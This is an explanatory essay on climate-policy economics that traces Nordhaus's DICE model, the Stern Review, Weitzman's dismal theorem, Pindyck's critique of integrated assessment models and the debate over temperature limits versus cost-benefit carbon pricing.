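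The harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide also depends on what everyone else emits. DICE-2023 puts the social cost of carbon in 2020 at $66 a tonne if current policies continue and at $50 on the best path, where the world warms less. The best tax equals the social cost on the best path, but only in a simplified economy. DICE leaves out existing taxes on energy and capital, which distort factory owners' choices, and assumes that every country takes part. Nordhaus thinks realistic assumptions about participation and policy might double the cost of cutting emissions.

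### How the recommendation moved

In *An Optimal Transition Path for Controlling Greenhouse Gases*, Nordhaus (1992) used the first version of DICE to compare five policies. He found that a modest carbon tax was efficient, while policies that held emissions or the climate steady had significant net costs. *Climate Change Policy*, a later article in *Energy Policy*, gives the initial tax as about $5 a ton. If that means a ton of carbon, as was usual at the time, it comes to about $1.40 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

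By the time Nordhaus received the Nobel Prize in 2018, the best price for 2020 was $43 a tonne of carbon dioxide. On the best path, the world would still warm by more than 3°C by 2100. There are other figures for "optimal" warming, some from Nordhaus himself. Kelleher, in *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize*, points out that Nordhaus's book *The Climate Casino* (2013) called 2.8°C optimal, while a slide at his Nobel lecture gave 4°C. Part of the gap may come from the choice of date, because temperatures on the 2016 version's best path are still rising in 2100.

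DICE-2023 recommends considerably less warming:

| | DICE-2016 | DICE-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming in 2100 if policy stays as it is | over 4°C | 3.6°C |
| Warming in 2100 on the best path | over 3°C | 2.6°C |
| Social cost of carbon in 2020 if policy stays as it is | $45 | $66 |
| Social cost of carbon in 2020 on the best path | $43 | $50 |
| Output lost at 3°C of warming | about 2% | 3.1% |
| Cost of zero emissions in the first period, as a share of output | 7.4% | 11% |
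| Present value of the gain from the best path | $30 trillion | $120 trillion |

The dollars are those of slightly different years, which matters little next to the fourfold rise in the last row.

Nordhaus (2018), in *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*, replaced the parts of the original 1992 model one at a time to find out what had changed. The social cost of carbon for 2015 rose from $5 to $31 a tonne. A new carbon cycle contributed most, and nearly all the other changes also raised it. The damage function rose by 60 per cent. The forecast of world output in 2100 rose three-and-a-half-fold, partly because Nordhaus had switched to exchange rates that adjust for local prices and partly because the early version expected productivity growth to fade after 2025. Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of their output forecasts "a complete disaster". The physical forecasts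 were much more accurate. The 1992 model put carbon dioxide in 2015 at 399 parts per million, and the actual figure was about 401.

The 2023 draft instead gives $18 a tonne for the 1992 model. That is about 3.6 times the $5 figure, and a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so one of the two figures probably mixes up the units. If $5 is right, the estimate has risen more than tenfold since 1992.

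Between 2016 and 2023 the damage coefficient nearly doubled and the discount rate fell a little. Barrage and Nordhaus also let governments control methane and other gases as well as industrial carbon dioxide, so policy could eliminate about 40 per cent more emissions. They replaced the carbon cycle with one in which oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of emissions as the total grows. They did not work out how much each change mattered.

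Higher damages can't be the whole explanation. For the Nobel lecture, Nordhaus ran the model with a damage function 3.5 times as steep as the standard one, and the best path still reached 3°C in 2100. With a similar damage function, in which 3°C of warming causes a loss of 9 per cent of output, the best path in the 2023 draft stays just below 2°C. Control over the other gases probably explains part of the difference. The newer version assumes that reaching zero emissions costs more, partly because it counts more gases, so cheaper clean energy doesn't explain the difference. Some estimates of the cost of renewable energy are well below the one in DICE, and using them would make the best path stricter still.

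### What the model is good for

Nordhaus has shared the code since the first version, so anyone who dislikes these results can rerun the model with other assumptions. The 2016 version has about 240 lines of working code and simulates a thousand years in five seconds. When the original paper appeared, a climate scientist wrote in *Pondering greenhouse policy* that it was a "giant methodological step forward", because so few economists had tried to balance the cost of controls against the cost of warming. Nordhaus had built that scientist's temperature model into DICE.

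Critics soon used the model to argue for stronger policy. Cline, in *Modelling economically efficient abatement of greenhouse gases*, used his own runs of DICE to argue for aggressive cuts. Fiddaman (1995), in *Formulation Experiments with a Simple Climate/Economy Model*, rebuilt it with a more detailed carbon cycle and an energy sector whose technology depends on past choices. Most of these changes led to substantially deeper cuts than Nordhaus had recommended. In 2020, *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* reached the conclusion in its title using the 2013 version with different inputs. Because they all used the same few equations, a reader can trace each disagreement to a particular assumption, which is hard to do when one expert just finds warming more alarming than another.

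DICE also supported a carbon price when most governments had none, and a government that followed its supposedly cautious advice would have done more than most did. In 2017 Nordhaus estimated the average world price at about $2 a tonne, while the model recommended $35 for 2020. By 2022 the average was still only about $6. Barrage and Nordhaus calculate that countries will eliminate 27 per cent of emissions by 2050, compared with 39 per cent on the best path, even if they keep their 2030 promises under the Paris Agreement and then raise the control rate (the share of emissions eliminated) at a little under half that pace.

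In *Den klimaøkonomiske forskning*, written for the Danish think tank CEPOS, Andersen (2025) argues only that such models, despite their uncertainties, show roughly whether a country's climate policy is in proportion to the harm it prevents. The range Andersen takes from DICE, 450 to 1,100 kroner a tonne, is wide but would still rule out a policy that costs 5,000. Some economists deny even this, arguing that the inputs are too arbitrary for the output to mean anything.

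### Whether the best path is safe

The main objection is that a path can be "optimal" in DICE and still pass temperatures that climate scientists consider dangerous. *The disconnect between economics and climate science* (2019), from the Union for Radical Political Economics (URPE), objects that Nordhaus's best path reaches 3.5°C in 2100 and keeps warming after that, even though, according to the model's own manual, its damage estimates leave out important harms. James Boyce, in a paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), writes that the carbon price DICE then recommended for 2050 would add about $1 to a gallon of gasoline in the United States, while keeping warming to 2.5°C would add $10. Fuel prices had moved by about $1 in the previous five years without any carbon price.

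Boyce's comparison is a little unfair, since a permanent rise changes what people buy and build more than a temporary one does. But 3.5°C is hard to defend by Nordhaus's own earlier standard, because it exceeds the 2 or 3°C that he treated in 1975 as the edge of the climate's natural range. In his Nobel lecture, he accepted recent evidence that even 2°C could be highly disruptive, especially to nature, and warned that melting ice sheets and shifting ocean currents would be hard to reverse.

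Nordhaus replies that a temperature target ignores the cost of reaching it. He says the world should aim for 1.5°C if that turns out to be easy, but if it required deep cuts in living standards in poor countries, it would be like burning down the village to save it. Governments have also delayed for so long that some targets may be out of reach. When Barrage and Nordhaus modelled a 1.5°C limit, emissions had to fall almost to zero within five years, which would take either a fall in output of about 75 per cent or an implausibly fast change in technology.

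He also questions whether peak temperature is the right thing to limit. Ice sheets and oceans respond slowly, so the average over a long period may matter more. The best path in the Nobel lecture is close to one that limits the 200-year average to 2°C. That helps with ice sheets, but it does not protect coral reefs or farm workers from the hottest years.

Nordhaus says that studies of climate damage show no sharp increase around 2°C, and that the best policy would be much stricter if they did. He is right that a limit needs a reason, and that a model can include that reason once somebody has measured it. But most of the studies stop at about 3°C and leave out extreme events and social unrest, so they would probably miss a threshold if there were one, and a smooth curve fitted to their results cannot contain one.

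DICE-2023 makes the dispute less important. In the 2016 version, limiting warming to 2.5°C left the world worse off than doing nothing. In the 2023 version, a 2°C limit gains $107 trillion, compared with $120 trillion on the best path. The stricter policy gives up about $12 trillion, or a fifth of 1 per cent of the present value of all future consumption. These figures assume that every country cooperates, which would be harder to achieve under the 2°C limit, with a carbon price of $200 in 2050, than on the best path, with a price of $115. Still, someone who doubts that a smooth curve describes the damage above 2°C could see the loss as a small amount to pay for insurance.

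## The case for early and strong climate policy

Nicholas Stern and Martin Weitzman favoured much stricter climate policy than Nordhaus did, for different reasons. Stern argued that unchecked warming would cost several times as much as preventing it. Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued that governments should cut emissions mainly as insurance, because a small chance of disaster could outweigh every other cost and benefit.

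### Five to twenty per cent, now and for ever

In 2006 Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, led a review of climate economics for the British government. His team concluded that leaving emissions unchecked would be like losing 5 to 20 per cent of consumption, now and for ever. They estimated that governments could avoid most of that loss for about 1 per cent of world output a year.

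The team used PAGE, an integrated assessment model built by Chris Hope of Cambridge University. PAGE samples its uncertain quantities at random, as Nordhaus and Yohe had done in 1983, so that unlikely but severe outcomes count towards the average. Most earlier studies relied on best guesses. Stern's central estimate is a loss of 10 to 11 per cent, which falls to about 5 if harms with no market price, such as illness, are left out. Assuming a stronger response from the climate adds about 4 points to the central estimate, and giving extra weight to losses in poor countries adds another 4 or 5, for a total of about 20.

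The phrase "now and for ever" describes a constant percentage loss equivalent to the damage over time. It doesn't mean that people in 2006 were already 10 per cent poorer because of warming. Stern's team calculated expected utility across all the simulated futures and found the steady, certain path of consumption that would be equally good. They did the same for a world without climate change, and the loss is the gap between the two paths' starting levels. On the Review's central assumptions, over 90 per cent of the loss comes after 2200. With logarithmic utility and the Review's pure time preference of 0.1 per cent a year, a loss of 20 per cent that starts in 200 years and never ends is equivalent to losing about 17 per cent now and for ever.

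The 1 per cent is the cost of keeping greenhouse gases below 550 parts per million, with other gases converted into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The level at the time was about 430. Studies of individual measures, such as insulation and wind power, gave much the same cost as models of the whole economy, though estimates ranged from a saving of 1 per cent to a cost of 3 per cent. Staying under the limit would prevent about nine-tenths of the loss, a gain of 9 or 10 per cent for a cost of 1 per cent.

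By 2008 Stern was putting less weight on PAGE than on a direct look at the risks. The Hadley Centre, a British climate research institute, had estimated how likely the world was to pass various temperatures in the long run:

| Greenhouse gases held at (parts per million) | Chance of passing 3°C | Chance of passing 4°C | Chance of passing 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| 550 | 69% | 24% | 7% |
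| 650 | 94% | 58% | 24% |
| 750 | 99% | 82% | 47% |

Stern expected unchecked emissions to raise greenhouse gas concentrations to 750 parts per million of CO2 equivalent or more by 2100. At 5°C of warming, he wrote, most of the world's ice would melt, the sea would eventually rise by 10 metres or more, and rivers from the Himalayas would run in torrents and then dry up. Countries with about half the world's people depend on those rivers.

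He also thought that waiting would be expensive. After 30 years of delay the level would be about 530, and staying under 550 from there would cost three or four times as much as starting at once. Acting early would bring cleaner air and more forest even if the danger turned out to be small, but if it turned out to be large, the damage from waiting might be irreversible.

### "Right for the wrong reasons"

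Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, summed up Stern's advice as "urgent, sharp, and immediate reductions" and traced it to a discount rate close to zero. The example above supports him. If pure time preference is 1.5 per cent a year instead of 0.1, the loss is equivalent to about 1 per cent now and for ever, instead of 17.

Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, objected to the logarithmic utility function because he thought it gave too little weight to inequality. If future generations will be richer, caring more about inequality means asking less of people today.

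Stern replied that his critics were overlooking risk. When his colleagues replaced every uncertain quantity in PAGE with its most likely value and left the ethics alone, the central loss fell from 10 or 11 per cent to 3 or 4. About two-thirds of it therefore came from the chance that things would turn out worse than expected. They also varied risk aversion and the exponent in the damage function, which sets how steeply harm rises with temperature:

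| Damage rises with warming to the power of | Loss, risk aversion 1 | Loss, risk aversion 1.5 | Loss, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| 2.5 | 16.5% | 10.0% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 29.3% | 29.1% |

Dasgupta's objection matters a great deal in the top row, where raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 cuts the loss by two-thirds, but hardly at all in the bottom row. Higher risk aversion gives less weight to people who are richer than we are but more weight to people whom a disaster has made poor, and when damage rises steeply the two effects nearly cancel. Even the smallest figure in the table is larger than the 1 per cent cost of prevention, though not by much. Stern later said that he would have chosen both a steeper damage curve and higher risk aversion.

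Weitzman thought Stern was "right for the wrong reasons". He considered the Review's discount rate too low, but suspected that the chance of a catastrophe might justify strong policy anyway. His 2007 article on the Review gave Stern some credit for stressing uncertainty informally. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he tried to work out what that uncertainty implied mathematically.

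### The dismal theorem

Weitzman started with climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. He averaged the upper ends of 22 published estimates and got roughly a 5 per cent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 10°C. These estimates left out the methane and carbon dioxide that warming could release from frozen soil. To include them he used the standard formula for feedback:

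S = 1.2 / (1 − g)

S is climate sensitivity, 1.2°C is the warming with no feedback, and g measures how strongly warming causes more warming. A sensitivity of 10°C means that g is 0.88. One study suggested that gas from the soil would add 0.067 to g, raising it to 0.947 and the sensitivity to almost 23°C. Weitzman settled on a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "unbelievably crude". They now look too high. In 2021 the IPCC put the very likely range at 2 to 5°C, not counting any such release from the soil.

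Weitzman thought his argument would hold whatever the exact numbers, because nobody can learn much about extremes from a limited record. If a quantity follows a bell curve of known width, extreme values are very rare. But researchers who have to estimate the width from a few observations must allow for the chance that the true curve is wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a curve called Student's t, which has almost the same middle but a fat tail. The chance of a value five standard deviations above the middle is about 1 in 3.5 million when the width is known, but about 1 in 3,700 when it is estimated from about ten observations. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number turns the curve back into a bell curve.

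The last step brings in consumption. Let y be the logarithm of future consumption, with today's consumption set to 1, so that y is 0 if nothing changes and falls towards minus infinity as consumption falls towards zero. The amount people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is

β × the sum over all values of y of e^(−γy) × f(y)

where β is the discount for time, γ is risk aversion, e^(−γy) is marginal utility (the value of an extra unit to people at that level of consumption) and f(y) is the probability. With risk aversion of 2, each time y falls by 1, marginal utility is 7.4 times as high. In a fat tail the probability falls much more slowly. If it shrinks with the tenth power of y, then going from −10 to −11 divides it by only 2.6, and going from −20 to −21 divides it by 1.6. Marginal utility therefore rises faster than probability falls, and the sum has no finite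 limit. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

The same is true of utility itself, as the table illustrates with round numbers. It again uses risk aversion of 2, and halving consumption lowers utility by 1 unit.

| Consumption falls to | Utility lost | Chance, fat tail | Expected loss so far | Chance, thin tail | Expected loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
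| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 500 | 0.29 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.69 | 1 in 100 million | 0.10 |
| 1/10,000 | 9,999 | 1 in 12,500 | 1.49 | 1 in 10 million billion | 0.10 |

The first two rows are enough to get the right answer with the thin tail, but with the fat tail every further row roughly doubles the total, so the answer depends on where the economist stops.

Weitzman assumed a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation ends, and set it using a number like the value of a statistical life. This makes the loss finite, so he did not conclude that the world should spend everything it has on climate policy, but the size of the loss is very sensitive to that number. If a society values its survival at 1,000 times yearly consumption, it would give up 83 per cent of its consumption to remove a 1 in 200 chance of extinction. At 100 times, which is close to the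 usual value of a statistical life, the figure is 33 per cent.

### Insurance against disaster

After several economists criticised the theorem, Weitzman (2011) restated the idea with less mathematics in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Bubbles trapped in Antarctic ice show that carbon dioxide stayed below 300 parts per million for 800,000 years and never rose by more than 25 parts per million within a thousand years. When Weitzman wrote, it had just risen by that much in ten years. Nobody has seen how the planet responds to such a change, so the evidence cannot rule out a very strong response.

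He compared two curves for climate sensitivity, one fat-tailed and one thin-tailed. Both give a 50 per cent chance of more than 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C, so they would be very hard to tell apart using ordinary evidence. But the chance of more than 10°C is 1.4 per cent on the fat-tailed curve and less than one in a million on the thin-tailed one. At about 11 to 12°C of warming, according to a study he cites, more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat could sometimes kill a person within about six hours.

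On the fat-tailed curve, the chance of warming eventually passing 10°C is 3.2 per cent if greenhouse gases settle at 700 parts per million and 0.8 per cent if they settle at 500. Weitzman thought this lower risk was the main reason to keep concentrations low. He suggested comparing the price of climate policy with what people already pay to protect themselves against unlikely disasters, such as house fires. He also wanted research on ways to cool the planet quickly in an emergency, such as putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, even though their side effects could be nasty.

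### What the theorem needs

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability curve matters but thought the theorem applied only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) went through those conditions in detail.

Utility has to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus shows how strange that is by imagining an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. A society with such a utility function would pay even if the chance of a collision were one in a number with a million zeros, which no real society would do.

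The tail also has to be fat enough. In the table above, the total would have approached a finite limit if the probability had fallen by clearly more than a factor of ten from one row to the next. Weitzman assumes a fat tail in the logarithm of consumption, which is much stronger than Nordhaus's assumption of a fat tail in consumption itself. Under Nordhaus's assumption, the expected loss is finite unless the tail is very fat or risk aversion is very high. Nordhaus saw little reason to prefer Weitzman's version. He pointed out that scientists' knowledge of climate sensitivity comes mostly from physics, while Weitzman treats it as if it came from a small sample.

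He then looked for evidence of how fat the tail is. In records for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, output per person fell by at least 15 per cent in 11 per cent of ten-year periods. Very deep slumps were rare enough that the theorem would hold only with risk aversion of about 4 or more, which is higher than economists usually find. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a country in ruins can import food and receive aid from its neighbours, while a ruined planet would have no such help. The data also cover only 57 years, and according to Weitzman, nobody can learn about extremes from such a short record.

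Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity is unlikely to be more than about 12°C, which would rule out the most extreme temperatures. But Weitzman had already argued that even if temperature has a ceiling, nobody knows how much harm reaching it would do.

Nordhaus also objected that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but doesn't include any policy, and this objection is harder to answer. An enormous expected loss justifies cutting emissions only to the extent that the cuts reduce it. Similarly, if no defence could stop the largest asteroids, they would give us no reason to spend more on asteroid defence, however terrible they were.

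Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted the fat tail but denied that it implies an infinite expected loss. He argued that an extra unit of consumption may be worth a great deal to people close to starvation, but not an infinite amount. He suggested capping marginal utility at the value of a statistical life or some multiple of it, which makes the expected loss finite however fat the tail is.

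If marginal utility is capped, a thin-tailed risk can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Pindyck compared two curves that both give about a 10 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C of warming. The thin-tailed curve makes extreme warming less likely, but it makes warming of between 2 and 4.5°C twice as likely. If marginal utility stops rising at any level of warming below about 10°C, people should pay more to avoid the thin-tailed risk. The example depends heavily on his damage function, in which 2°C of warming destroys two-thirds of consumption. If lower levels of warming did less damage, the extreme cases would matter more. But his broader point that a small and finite chance of catastrophe can be reason enough to act still holds.

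In 2013 the economist Antony Millner reviewed these exchanges. He found that Weitzman could avoid most of the objections to the fat tail by changing the set-up, but not the objection to the utility function. That left the question of how bad a catastrophe is for society as a whole. Millner showed that some reasonable-looking ways of adding up people's welfare make a catastrophe infinitely bad even when it is only finitely bad for each person.

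### More than one catastrophe

If an unlimited expected loss justified unlimited spending on climate change, it would also justify it for every other risk with a fat tail. Weitzman listed about half a dozen candidates, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems", and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". Weitzman replied that other dangers are no reason to ignore climate change, which worried him more. He thought that modified crops were unlikely to cause a disaster, because natural selection had already tested countless genetic changes, and that astronomers knew the odds of a large asteroid strike to be tiny. These comparisons are sensible, but they rest on ordinary judgements of probability and not on the theorem, which cannot rank two infinite losses.

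The problem remains when the losses are finite. Pindyck imagined twelve possible catastrophes, each of which society would pay 10 per cent of its output to avoid if it were the only one. Paying that much for all twelve would take 120 per cent of output. The other dangers make preventing each catastrophe slightly more valuable, because they leave people poorer and less able to bear another loss. But unless there are only a few catastrophes, the limit on what society can spend matters more.

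Under the general rule that Ian Martin and Pindyck worked out in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), a society should sometimes leave a catastrophe alone even though preventing it would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. This is because each project takes a share of consumption, and every further sacrifice hurts more than the last. With risk aversion of 2, the rule implies that people would give up 57 per cent of consumption to prevent all twelve of Pindyck's catastrophes. If preventing each one cost 9 per cent of consumption, every project would pass the test on its own, but society should carry out only two.

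### How much insurance to buy

None of these replies shows that economists can ignore the tail. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, called for careful analysis of extreme events and found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that the IPCC calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is below 5 per cent. Most events people insure against, such as a car crash or an early death, are that unlikely in a given year. He estimates that extremely unlikely outcomes account for at least half of the expected loss from climate change.

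A rough calculation illustrates the insurance argument using only finite losses. Suppose that holding greenhouse gases at 500 parts per million instead of 700 costs 2 per cent of consumption, and that its only benefit is a lower chance of warming above 10°C. With risk aversion of 2 and Weitzman's fat-tailed curve, the policy is worth its cost if 10°C of warming would cut consumption by at least about half. On his thin-tailed curve, the cut would have to be at least about 95 per cent. Counting benefits at lower temperatures would strengthen the case on both curves.

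The calculation also leaves out time, and 10°C of warming would probably take centuries. With a pure time preference of 1.5 per cent a year, a loss of utility 200 years away counts for about a twentieth as much as the same loss today. Weitzman thought the dismal theorem made arguments about discounting secondary, since an infinite loss divided by 20 is still infinite, but the discount rate matters again once the loss is finite.

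Weitzman wanted modellers to simulate disasters that destroy 99 per cent or more of consumption before cutting off the tail of the probability distribution. He also wanted them to tell governments that their estimates could be arbitrarily wrong, depending on where they cut off the tail and what they assumed about damage at high temperatures.

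## The case that climate models cannot yield a usable number

Weitzman wanted modellers to attach a warning to their estimates, but Pindyck thought governments would do better without the models. In his 2013 *Journal of Economic Literature* article, *Climate Change Policy*, he asked what integrated assessment models tell us and answered "Very little." He still favoured an immediate carbon tax, though he distrusted the calculations behind Stern's advice as much as those behind Nordhaus's.

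### Pindyck's case against the models

Nordhaus's work at the time implied a social cost of carbon of about $20 a tonne or less, and Stern's implied more than $200. Pindyck pointed out that each would have moved towards the other's answer by using the other's inputs, and that there is no economic basis for deciding whose inputs are right. He thinks that policy makers should choose the rate of pure time preference, and that it could be positive, zero or even negative. Reasonable values of risk aversion run from about 1 to 4. A modeller who is free to choose both inputs can get almost any result.

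Pindyck's second complaint is about the climate's response to carbon dioxide. In the feedback formula that Weitzman used, a small error in g, the strength of the feedback, can produce a large error in predicted warming. Raising g from 0.65 to 0.75 adds 1.4°C to climate sensitivity, but raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 16°C. The US government's modellers used a curve that treats g as normally distributed, and Pindyck objected that nobody knows whether it is. His complaint is somewhat weaker since the IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity in 2021.

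He was harshest about the damage function. Physics at least constrains a modeller's temperature estimates, but there is no economic theory of how output should fall as the world warms, so modellers "make up" a formula. They then choose its coefficients to match the common view that 2 or 3°C would do little harm. Nordhaus had supported his numbers with an IPCC estimate for 4°C of warming, which the IPCC had taken from a survey of models like his.

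A formula that relates warming to lost output is least reliable at high temperatures. Suppose two curves each give a loss of 3 per cent of output at 3°C. The loss at 6°C is 12 per cent if damage rises with the square of warming, and 48 per cent if it rises with the fourth power. Economists cannot tell from weather records which curve is right, because the records cover short periods and small changes in temperature.

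Pindyck thinks the social cost of carbon depends mainly on the chance of a catastrophe, by which he means a very large fall in welfare, whatever temperature causes it. If he is right, the models are weakest on the factor that matters most, and an official figure such as $21 a tonne suggests knowledge that nobody has.

### Asking the experts directly

Pindyck compared the problem to nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Nobody could calculate the odds from data, so analysts worked with outcomes and probabilities that seemed plausible, and the results still helped them judge arms control. He proposed doing the same for climate change. Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, asked experts how likely various losses of output were, without asking what would cause them, and how far emissions growth would have to fall to rule out the worst. He then calculated

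average social cost of carbon = present value of the losses avoided / emissions avoided

where future emissions are discounted too. In his worked example, an imaginary expert sees a 5 per cent chance that warming will cut output by 20 per cent within 50 years, and a 4 per cent chance that it will cut output by half. Removing both possibilities is worth $89 trillion and means avoiding 1.1 trillion tonnes, which gives $81 a tonne.

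The discount rate matters much less than usual because the same rate applies to the top and bottom of the fraction. Raising it from 2.5 to 6 per cent divides the benefit by 27 but only cuts the answer from $121 to $65. This result depends on the cost of avoiding a tonne staying constant, which is doubtful when clean technology is getting cheaper.

In spring 2016 Pindyck emailed 6,833 authors of highly cited work on climate change. About 1,000 responded, but only about 9 per cent of those he contacted gave usable answers. He fitted three different probability curves to each group's answers, which produced a range of estimates:

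| Answers included | People | Social cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| All but the top and bottom 5 per cent | 534 | $209 to $295 |
| The same, confident respondents only | 230 | $108 to $138 |
| All but the top and bottom 10 per cent | 409 | $147 to $243 |
| The same, confident respondents only | 212 | $67 to $86 |

When he instead calculated a figure for each person, the average was $174 for economists and $316 for climate scientists. The US government was then using about $40. Most of the variation came from beliefs about damage, since he had fixed the discount rate at 3 per cent for everyone. The curves fitted to all 534 people imply about a 26 per cent chance that warming will cut output by at least a fifth within 50 years.

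The survey is weak evidence for these alarming numbers. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and some may have exaggerated. Climate scientists may not know what GDP includes. Careless guesses about rare events also tend to be too high, because probabilities cannot fall below zero. Pindyck lists most of these problems himself and declines to name a single figure. His method also requires an arbitrary choice about whose opinions to count, which can more than quadruple the answer, though the choice is at least easy to see.

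As a compromise, Howard and Sylvan (2016) proposed calibrating the models to a survey of a wide range of experts, so that the results would depend less on the opinions of the few economists who built them.

### One consumer and one market failure

*The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change* (Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor, 2021) objects to the structure of the models as well as their inputs. In the standard model, a single imaginary person lives forever, consumes one all-purpose good and loses a smoothly rising share of it as the world warms. The only market failure is the harm done by greenhouse gases.

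A smooth curve cannot represent a tipping point, such as an ice sheet that keeps melting after temperatures stop rising. Researchers have added tipping points to some models, but Stern and colleagues think the deeper problem is that nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone give each a probability, and calculating expected utility requires both.

Their second objection is that real markets fail in several ways at once. A family may be unable to borrow for insulation that would pay for itself, and a carbon tax raises its heating bill without getting it a loan. Few people will buy electric cars before there are chargers, and few companies will build chargers before there are cars. Inventors capture only part of the value of their inventions, and buyers often can't tell how much carbon went into a product. Closing a coal plant also cleans the local air, a benefit that a carbon price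 leaves out. Stern and colleagues conclude that governments need loans, standards, planning and research funding as well as a carbon price, and that fixing these failures would make cutting emissions cheaper than the models suggest.

Technology is the clearest case. In DICE, clean technology gets cheaper as time passes, which is a reason to wait. But suppose the cost of a solar panel falls by a fifth each time total production doubles. A $100 panel costs $80 after one doubling and $64 after two, but it still costs $100 in twenty years if nobody buys any. This effect, which economists call learning by doing, makes early purchases more valuable because they lower the price for everyone who buys later. Turner (2019) notes that in 2010 the International Energy Agency expected solar equipment to get 70 per cent cheaper by 2030, and that this had happened by 2017.

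Modellers can include learning in their equations. *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change* (Coppens, Dietz and Venmans, 2024) compares models in which technology improves by itself with models in which it improves through use or research. Stern and colleagues grant that corrected models often recommend something close to the Paris targets. They see this as another reason to distrust the models, because modest changes in the assumptions move the answer so far. Published estimates of the social cost of carbon run from minus $13 to $2,387 a tonne. Careful studies also disagree widely, although the extremes of this range show little about them.

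### A limit first, then the cheapest route

In 2008 Stern wanted to set a ceiling on greenhouse gases and meet it cheaply. He, Stiglitz and Taylor propose doing the same with a limit on warming, which they call a guardrail, instead of searching for a best path. The limit rules out any path with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Drink-driving laws similarly set a maximum blood alcohol level without calculating the ideal amount for each driver. Nordhaus's 1975 model took nearly the same approach as the guardrail.

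The advantage of a limit is that people can agree on it without agreeing on a discount rate, a damage function or exact probabilities. They only have to accept that going past it carries a serious risk of disaster and that staying below it is affordable. More than 190 countries accepted this in Paris in 2015.

Once there is a limit, a model can estimate the carbon price needed to meet it. The Roosevelt Institute (2022), an American think tank, complained that the official US value for 2030, $62 a tonne, was far below the price needed to meet the country's climate targets. But the official value estimates the harm from emitting a tonne, while the price needed to meet the targets estimates the cost of avoiding the last tonne they rule out.

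Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) argue that basing the carbon price on a target leaves the target itself without any economic test. Politicians choose it, and economists can then only work out how to reach it cheaply. A government without a target, like the first Trump administration, would have a carbon price of zero. Target-based prices are also no more certain than the social cost of carbon. Estimates of the price needed to keep warming to 1.5°C run from $135 to $5,500 a tonne, largely because they depend on technologies not yet on the market. Britain has used target-based prices since 2009, and its analysts lowered them considerably by assuming that the country could buy emission cuts abroad after 2030.

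Stern and colleagues admit that their method cannot determine what the limit should be. They would set a limit only if the world could afford to meet it, which amounts to a rough cost-benefit test with most of the calculation left out. A strict limit also gives governments little guidance once they miss it. If 1.5°C is out of reach, they still need to know how much to spend on stopping at 1.7°C instead of 1.9°C, which depends on the marginal costs and benefits.

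### Keen's harsher charge

The economist Steve Keen went much further in *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change* (2020). He argued that economists had understated the damage from warming at least tenfold, and that it might threaten civilisation. He mainly criticised Nordhaus's early work, which treated nearly nine-tenths of American output as almost immune to warming, largely because it is produced indoors. Keen also objected to predicting the effects of warming by comparing hot and cold places today. Florida is warmer than Maine and not much poorer, but that comparison is little help in predicting what happens when rainfall, sea level and harvests change everywhere at once.

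Economists have largely accepted the criticism of comparing places, and many newer studies follow the same place through hotter and cooler years. But showing that a method is bad does not show that the true figure is ten times higher. Studies that use newer evidence and add up losses in areas such as farming, health and coasts mostly still find direct costs below 10 per cent of output at the levels of warming they consider. These findings are a good answer to the claim that heat and failed harvests alone would end civilisation, but less of an answer to the fear that mass migration could lead to war, because the studies leave that out.

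### Why a regulator needs some number

The US Department of Transportation once declined to put a value on cutting carbon dioxide emissions, but a federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2007 (EnergyNow 2021). The judges accepted that estimates varied, but ruled that the value was "certainly not zero". Three years later, the government published its first official social cost of carbon in an appendix to an energy-efficiency rule.

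The court had a good point. Suppose a fuel-economy rule costs $500 million more than it saves in fuel and avoids 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, for a net cost of $25 a tonne. The rule fails its cost-benefit test if nobody puts a value on the carbon, but passes if each tonne does more than $25 of harm. The regulator needs a figure, but often only one good enough to show whether the harm is above or below $25, and even the lowest estimates in the survey table are good enough for that.

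Pindyck agrees with the modelers more than his criticism suggests. In 2013 he described the case for using the government's figure as a rough starting point for a carbon tax. *Pricing Carbon When We Don't Know the Right Price*, which he wrote for the Cato Institute, argued that the first task was to establish that the cost of carbon emissions is positive. According to a review from the Independent Institute, his later book *Climate Future* repeats his criticism of the models but still calls for cutting emissions as much as possible.

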